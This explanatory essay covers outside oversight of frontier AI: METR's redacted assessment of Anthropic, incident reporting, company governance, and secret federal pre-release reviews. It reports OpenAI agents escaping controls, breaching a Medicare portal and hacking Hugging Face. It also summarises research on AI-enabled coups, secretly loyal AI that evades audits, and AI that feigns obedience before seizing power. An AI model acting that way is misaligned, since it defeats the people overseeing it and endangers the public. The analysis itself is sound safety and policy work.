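The most detailed outside look at an AI company's internal work so far was a study of Anthropic, done at the company's invitation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether it was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

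METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

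The estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. But outsiders would have struggled to make any estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise no change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

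Anthropic's own public account was a poor substitute because it left out most of the company's doubt. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

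In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

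Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Congress's auditors left readers in a similar position in 1986, when they rejected a report that X-ray laser instruments were flawed but couldn't publicly explain why.

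METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access and gets free use of their models. A company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Still, METR publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic, two weeks before the company first sold shares to the public, which is good evidence that this dependence did not silence it. The bigger limitation is that the assessment covered only one company, which had volunteered.

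Anthropic has since given METR more permanent access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it can publish.

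On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the company had already promised its own analysis. Securities law entitled investors to this information, but nobody had a legal right to the evidence METR saw.

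### When something goes wrong

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Officials had every reason to investigate and ample powers to do so, but they did not know about the breach for at least two months.

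American state laws would not have solved this problem. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it provides no channel to a foreign government. The officials might not have received a report anyway. When OpenAI agents escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

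SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks California should have adopted his broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A high threshold keeps a small office from being overwhelmed by minor reports. But if an agent breaks into another company's computers, officials would want to know before something worse happens, and it is hard to see why they should have to wait for an injury.

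The Federal Trade Commission can question AI companies without an AI-specific law, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

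The FTC can subpoena the internal records that companies leave out of their summaries for California. But its authority doesn't fit internal deployment well. Investigators can ask whether a company misled customers about a product, but a company that never mentions an internal model may not have misled anyone. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss the commissioners at will, so a White House could press them to pursue a company it disliked or to leave a friendly one alone.

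### Why companies keep secrets

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the redacted details commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

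This is a serious argument, because a rival could copy a research method from a description of it, whereas nobody could copy a telephone-records programme from a description of its legal basis. Kwon and Casper warn that foreign governments may also try to steal internal models, which can be more capable and valuable than anything on sale. According to Reuters reporting carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

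The facts that would best show evaluators a danger can also be trade secrets. If a new training method makes a model improve quickly, nobody can fully explain the risk without describing the method. A company has a financial interest in what it redacts, even if its safety reasons are sincere.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but not for limiting a regulator to a summary. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets under confidentiality rules. Kwon and Casper admit that an equivalent for AI would need secure buildings and expert staff. It would also increase the risk of leaks, a concern intelligence agencies raise about briefing more legislators. Federal testing of models shortly before release would not replace such a regulator, because a company may have used a model internally for months by then.

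### Who can overrule management?

If no regulator knows about an internal model, the company's directors are best placed to stop its use. Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows that ordinary shareholders have almost no say in who its directors are or what they do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

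The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but amending the company's rules can change it.

Anthropic's arrangement serves some of the same purpose as the independent commissions that Congress once protected from the president. A board that shareholders can't replace may find it easier to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. But shareholders also can't intervene if the founders make reckless decisions, and the trustees depend largely on the company for their information. A trustee who challenged management over an internal model would be in much the same position as Weber's minister, facing specialists who know the work and hold the files.

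A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds formal authority over OpenAI. Under the restructuring that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. Directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they consider safety and security. But the committee's best-defined power is over release, and a company can gain a great deal from a model before releasing it.

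When the new structure began, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. People who serve on both boards are partly overseeing themselves, so Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they had given employees and investors little explanation, and the company could not operate without its staff.

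Voters in Delaware and California have some indirect influence over OpenAI's structure because they elect their states' attorneys general. These officials could negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring because the company began as a charity, and the law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. They lack this authority over Anthropic, which has been a business from the start.

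## Could a small group use AI to take power unnoticed?

OpenAI's directors could not keep Sam Altman out in 2023 because almost all the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive who ordered something plainly wrong might meet the same resistance, and so might a president. Large projects need many people, who can refuse, resign, work slowly or talk to a reporter. Johnnie Walters used this power when he locked Nixon's list of opponents in his safe. Formal checks also depend on people's power to refuse, since a court order restrains a president only if officials obey the court.

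Even armed force depends on cooperation. In *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson uses this theory to explain how a tenth of an army can prevail over the rest. If the plotters seem to have won and nobody objects, everyone else falls into line. This tendency also protects mature democracies. Soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so a general would struggle to recruit even the first tenth. Governing after a coup also takes cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced so much discontent that it handed power back.

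A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide, because each additional participant makes it more likely that someone will speak up. The same is true of each additional person who observes a faulty programme.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Davidson, who works at the Oxford research organisation Forethought, wrote its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. By advanced AI they mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. They estimate that AI companies could probably run millions of copies or more by 2030. Their definition of a coup includes both sudden takeovers by force and gradual ones, in which a head of state removes one check after another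 until none is left. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of the gradual kind.

Their first risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him would no longer need to persuade people to carry out his orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. They imagine a government that buys military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would defy the intention of the American constitution, but he is not confident that the text rules it out.

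The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger here because they control how the systems are built. A compromised system that helped build later ones might pass its loyalty on to them, and a government could then unknowingly buy AI that answered to a company's chief executive. In Pozen's terms, this would be a deep secret if officials had no reason to suspect it.

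The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company would have good safety reasons to keep an AI that can design weapons away from the public, and perhaps from most of its own staff. Its executives might exempt themselves, and senior officials might demand access, citing national security. These few people would have much better advice on strategy, law and hacking than anyone trying to stop them. As AI took over the research, fewer employees would know what the newest models could do, so fewer could warn anyone.

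These risks reinforce one another. For instance, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI could give an AI system a hidden loyalty that auditors with weaker systems would miss.

### What exists now

This argument is about a possible future and rests on analogy and partial evidence. Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The first two also require governments and armies to adopt such AI widely.

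Some of the conditions for this already exist. A few companies dominate the field. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through software interfaces. Those companies use models internally for months before releasing them. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a UK government study in which models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested research models and found that outside audits detected few hidden loyalties, while checks of the training data detected them reliably.

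Other premises are still predictions. No country has replaced its army with robots, and nobody has shown that an AI can outmanoeuvre a government's generals, lawyers and politicians. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training.

The historical analogies are incomplete too. Davidson points to the "banana republics", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup, but he knows of no coup by an arms manufacturer. He suggests this is because such companies need soldiers to use their weapons and armies buy from several suppliers. He thinks AI could change both conditions, but we can't tell from past coups whether it will.

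Davidson told an interviewer that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He then justified it with two uncertain steps, each 40% likely, which multiply to 16%, and wondered whether his estimate should be higher. The figure is mostly a sign of how seriously he takes the risk.

### Power without a coup

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody stages a coup. She describes two more gradual processes that could lead to this.

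If AI did most of the work, income would shift from workers to the owners of AI. Governments would collect most of their taxes from a few companies and would have less self-interest in keeping citizens healthy and content, as already happens in states that live on oil revenue. Citizens would also lose the ability to pressure them by threatening to strike. Davidson said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to compete and may soon stop needing them. The shift in income would have to be enormous, since no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

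The other process weakens public understanding. Events might move too fast for people to follow without AI, and their AI advisers might favour the companies that built them. Powerful people could also deliberately confuse the public. Hadshar worries particularly about journalists and judges, who do much of the checking on everyone else's behalf. A judge who uses an AI system to select the relevant documents cannot easily tell what it left out.

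In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in March 2026, she describes what this might look like in the United States. Elections continue, but the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and voters elect whoever offers the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Because there is no visible coup, opponents may never have an obvious moment to rally.

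Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, found it hard to believe that people would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar replied that Americans would probably keep the vote, but that it would matter less. She also said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her argument rests mainly on AI replacing most human labour. AI has improved quickly since they recorded the conversation in December 2025, but that does not establish that it will replace most human labour.

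*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish lasting disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it should explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar's explanation is that elections, strikes and a free press all depend on citizens who understand what is happening and have something to withhold. But she describes the effect on public understanding as the least studied part of her account. She also accepts that power may stay distributed, since voters, the media and most of today's elites would lose out and would resist if they could tell what was going on.

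Hadshar's article and Forethought's report are not independent sources. She worked on both, and Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's problems.

The three routes to power differ in how much secrecy they need:

| Route | Need for secrecy | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A head of state adopts AI that is openly loyal to him | Low, because he can claim legal authority | Courts, legislators and officials, if they act before the AI replaces their staff |
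| A company's leader hides a loyalty in its AI | High, perhaps for years | Auditors, employees and military security staff |
| Wealth and influence gradually concentrate | Low, because each step may be legal | Voters and rival institutions, if they understand the change |

### Would a government notice?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether governments would notice a project close to a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone thought success was near. He expected agencies to start watching once respected scientists took the prospect seriously, and thought a government might nationalise any project that made enough progress. Tracking the few best-funded projects seemed easier to him than finding every small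 one, but he worried that AI research, unlike an attempt to copy a human brain, needed only a personal computer.

The leading AI companies are easy to find, and officials know which ones to watch. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and nobody can hide the data centres it requires. Governments are also paying attention, much as Bostrom predicted. A commission that advises Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, the FTC has subpoenaed two companies, and California and the European Union require some reports.

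They know much less about what those companies' unreleased models can do. METR needed an invitation and more than two months inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving. In a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord*, James Tillman points out that some recent models keep getting better at a task when they receive far more computing power than they typically used on any one task in training. A tester with an ordinary budget could therefore underestimate what the same model would do for a company that can devote a data centre to it. Tillman adds that outsiders mostly can't see this effect, because they don't know how much computing power the company used for each task in training.

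### Can rival companies check one another?

Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage depends on one project getting far ahead. If several companies stay level, each has a reason to expose the others, much as political parties do. Davidson accepts much of this. Two companies that built their systems separately could inspect each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot and the other's shut it down.

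Forethought replies that rival AI companies may not stay evenly matched. Costs are rising, the first company to automate its own research might pull ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the projects for security reasons. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* adds that automation would shift power from workers to owners no matter how many companies competed. Models that anyone can download widen access, but running them on a large scale takes hardware that a few firms control.

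Rival companies also can't install their own AI in the government's robots, so competition seems to be a reasonable check on a company with something to hide but a poor one on a president who acts openly.

Another LessWrong post, *The coup that arrived early*, argues that exclusive access already exists, citing Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to AI that finds software flaws. The post does not accuse anyone of bad intentions, but it stretches the term. Forethought itself thinks the people who secure critical systems should get such abilities first. Separate organisations can also watch one another, a check that is missing when a lone executive has a private model.

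### Would soldiers be hard to replace, and would the AI obey?

Davidson raises one of the better objections to his own argument. A future army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and a company that wanted secret control would have to reach enough of them unnoticed. Contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign spies in their supply chains. He thinks gaining secret control this way might be impossible.

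Forethought counters that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a plotter would not need the whole army. A government that feared losing a war might also rush new weapons into service with few checks. These points support the concern about heads of state more than the concern about companies. A president could order the army's security staff to accept the systems, so he would not need to hide anything from them. But he would have to win the public argument for the systems while human soldiers still held the weapons.

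The AI might also disobey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous systems will act in ways no government can control and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. Unemployment is less of a threat to these states if Hadshar is right that citizens without work have less bargaining power. The loss of control over AI is more serious. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that an executive who built a secretly loyal AI should fear that it was deceiving him too.

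Davidson replied that the executive might have much better evidence about the system than any outsider, and that companies may deploy AI widely despite some doubt about its loyalty. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to push his AI into the armed forces faster than his competitors did, and that anyone worried about losing control of it would hesitate. The chance that the AI would disobey the plotter is not much comfort to the public. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed for a while with AI that only seemed obedient, until the AI took power for itself.

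### The risk of too much state control

Fear of a private coup could lead people to give the state too much power. Hadshar admits that government supervision of AI companies may make a coup by a company less likely but a coup by an official more likely. Her article also warns that publicity about the danger could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to grab power before someone else does.

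Davidson thinks present safeguards are so weak that a single, very carefully designed government project could reduce the risk. He would still prefer several regulated companies, and Forethought advises against merging them unless necessary to reduce other dangers. Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that AI systems that always enforced the law might make a country too hard to change.

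A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already brought some of these questions to court. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute a "warning shot". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

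The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both sides could find support in Forethought's report, because a company that can alter the army's AI might build a secret loyalty into it, and a government that accepts no conditions might use the AI against its own citizens. Forethought had hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. But the Pentagon was able to penalise the company that asked for such terms.

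## What happens when the overseer works in secret?

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in court, other federal officials were setting up a way to review the most capable AI models before companies release them. They have not published the rules. Congress passed a statute to create the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which also did most of its work in secret, but it never voted on the AI reviews. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the rules, alleges that even Congress has not seen them.

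### A voluntary order and a ninety-minute deadline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. President Trump called off a first attempt to sign an order on advanced models because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which told agencies to design a process with three parts:

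- The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

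Participation is voluntary, and one clause denies that the order authorises any mandatory licensing of AI models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, already tested AI models and published its findings. About a week after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies put the order into effect, though it kept testing privately. Some officials resented the instruction because they thought Cairncross was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, wanted it to have more resources and responsibility.

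The halt may have been short or partial. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, so publishing that assessment revealed nothing about an unreleased American model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released days before. The letter required an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and cut off access worldwide. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this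 export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. Protect Democracy says the government lifted all controls on both models, but the National Law Review reported in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. Both could be right if Anthropic kept limiting access after the legal restriction ended.

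The government may have had good reason to act, as even some of its critics accept. But businesses around the world lost a product for almost three weeks because of a letter they could not read, and the government never published a notice of it in the Federal Register.

### What outsiders know about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day officials went through it with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and learned that the White House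 did not plan to publish the framework. Officials also told them about plans for a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people who described that meeting to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which users can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, companies would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. It's also unclear whether companies may share a model with foreign governments during this period, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

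Two of these choices leave large gaps. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would miss any earlier internal use. The framework also excludes downloadable models. This protects open research and smaller companies, but a review before release would be most useful for these models because developers can't recall them afterward.

| Part of the review | What the public can see |
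|---|---|
| Purpose and broad outline | Published in the executive order |
| Hacking tests and the threshold for coverage | Classified, as the order announced |
| Text of the framework | Withheld |
| Specific legal authority | Withheld |
| Names of trusted partners, and how officials choose them | Withheld |
| Results of each review | No duty to publish |

Companies don't have to disclose that they took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it in September, calling the process "productive".

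### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now in effect issues licences, meaning permission that someone must get before acting. He points to what happened after the action against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open them to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

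People with quite different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework was ready.

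The argument is strongest for June, when Anthropic could not legally offer its models to foreigners without a licence and OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

It's harder to say whether the framework itself is compulsory. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July (Forlini, 2026), but a company might want a review for its own reasons. For example, a bank or hospital may be more willing to buy a model that security officials have examined. The test would be a company refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, but no such case seems to have become public.

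If this is licensing, it lacks most of the normal protections. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a refusal in writing and appeal. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out that the order limits access to 30 days but leaves unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a model should be free for release when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

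### The lawsuit over sixty pages

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

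The group sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month, partly because Congress had to decide whether to extend a 2015 law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information. An official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law, so members were being asked to support a programme whose terms they had not seen. Protect Democracy said it did not want the classified tests or thresholds.

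The science office soon produced 132 pages and blacked out almost everything on them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority.

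On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did supply an index describing each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index and the letter that came with it:

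| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged government communications |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

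The index shows that officials were clearing organisations for early access more than a month before the framework was finished. It lists no document described as the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies found no such document or the programme has been running without written terms for companies.

The national security ground is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. That exemption covers only properly classified records, and the official who refused to publish the framework had called it unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which government rules have allowed even after someone requests a document. Or only a few passages may be classified, but then the law normally requires an agency to release whatever it can separate from them, and the government said in its letter that it could separate nothing.

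The claim of privilege is also stronger for some records than for others. The privilege protects candid advice given before a decision, which plainly covers a draft with lawyers' comments. The claim is weaker for the framework, because it was a finished policy that officials had already discussed with outside companies. But a separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so the government might still win on the framework.

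The government's position on legal authority is the most troubling. The published order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and the only record the government identified as explaining more is the draft it claims is privileged. A court could uphold that claim, and the public would still not know which law lets officials do this. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds.

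### The case for confidentiality

The administration has barely explained itself. It has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Readers have to piece together most of the rest of its case from the October letter.

Keeping the tests secret makes good sense. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The case for hiding the partners' names is also reasonable. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. If the names were published, hackers who wanted to use a powerful model before its release would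 also know which organisations to break into.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review such models and keep some technical details secret, but she objects that export-control rules have managed this for decades without hiding everything. Officials publish thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so that companies know when the rules apply, but keep their assessment methods classified. She thinks officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review.

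That comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read off the length of a key, while a model's measured ability to hack depends on how someone tests it and may surprise its own developer. De Mooy admits that the amount of computing used in training is only a rough substitute, because later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computing. But this problem affects only the threshold. The government could still publish the time limits, the legal authority, the rules for choosing partners and a yearly count of reviews without revealing any test questions.

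The choice of partners needs outside scrutiny most. By early August roughly 100 organisations had early access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and refusing it to the other party's. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but an outsider who suspected it would have no list to check, and an excluded company might not know what it had been denied.

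Secrecy can also make the reviews worse. Protect Democracy contrasts the federal reviews with the response after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Other developers could learn from both accounts, but they can't tell whether the federal reviews test for this kind of failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because explaining a past accident is less risky than publishing a future test. But it shows that a company and its evaluators can discuss a serious security failure in detail.

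### Can a democracy debate its own secrets?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson offered a way to judge such disputes in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, but some policies fail if everyone knows about them. Thompson argued that a democracy may keep a secret if the decision to keep it is itself open to public debate. For example, voters can argue about whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning where the cars are.

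The classified hacking tests come close to meeting this standard. The president announced in a published order that they would be secret, so anyone can debate that choice. The framework does much worse. The public learned from an unnamed official that it would be withheld, with no real reason given, and the formal grounds appeared three months later, in answer to a lawsuit. Voters can hardly debate whether the legal authority should be secret when they don't know what kind of authority it is.

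Rahul Sagar is less hopeful about this kind of debate. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that outsiders usually can't tell justified secrecy from abuse, because they would need the hidden information to do so. Judges could ask to see it, but they tend to defer to officials on what would harm national security. Legislators can receive secret briefings, but then the public has to trust the legislators, who may be careless or too friendly with the agency. On this view, a public debate could settle which kinds of secret are acceptable without showing whether officials kept to the agreement.

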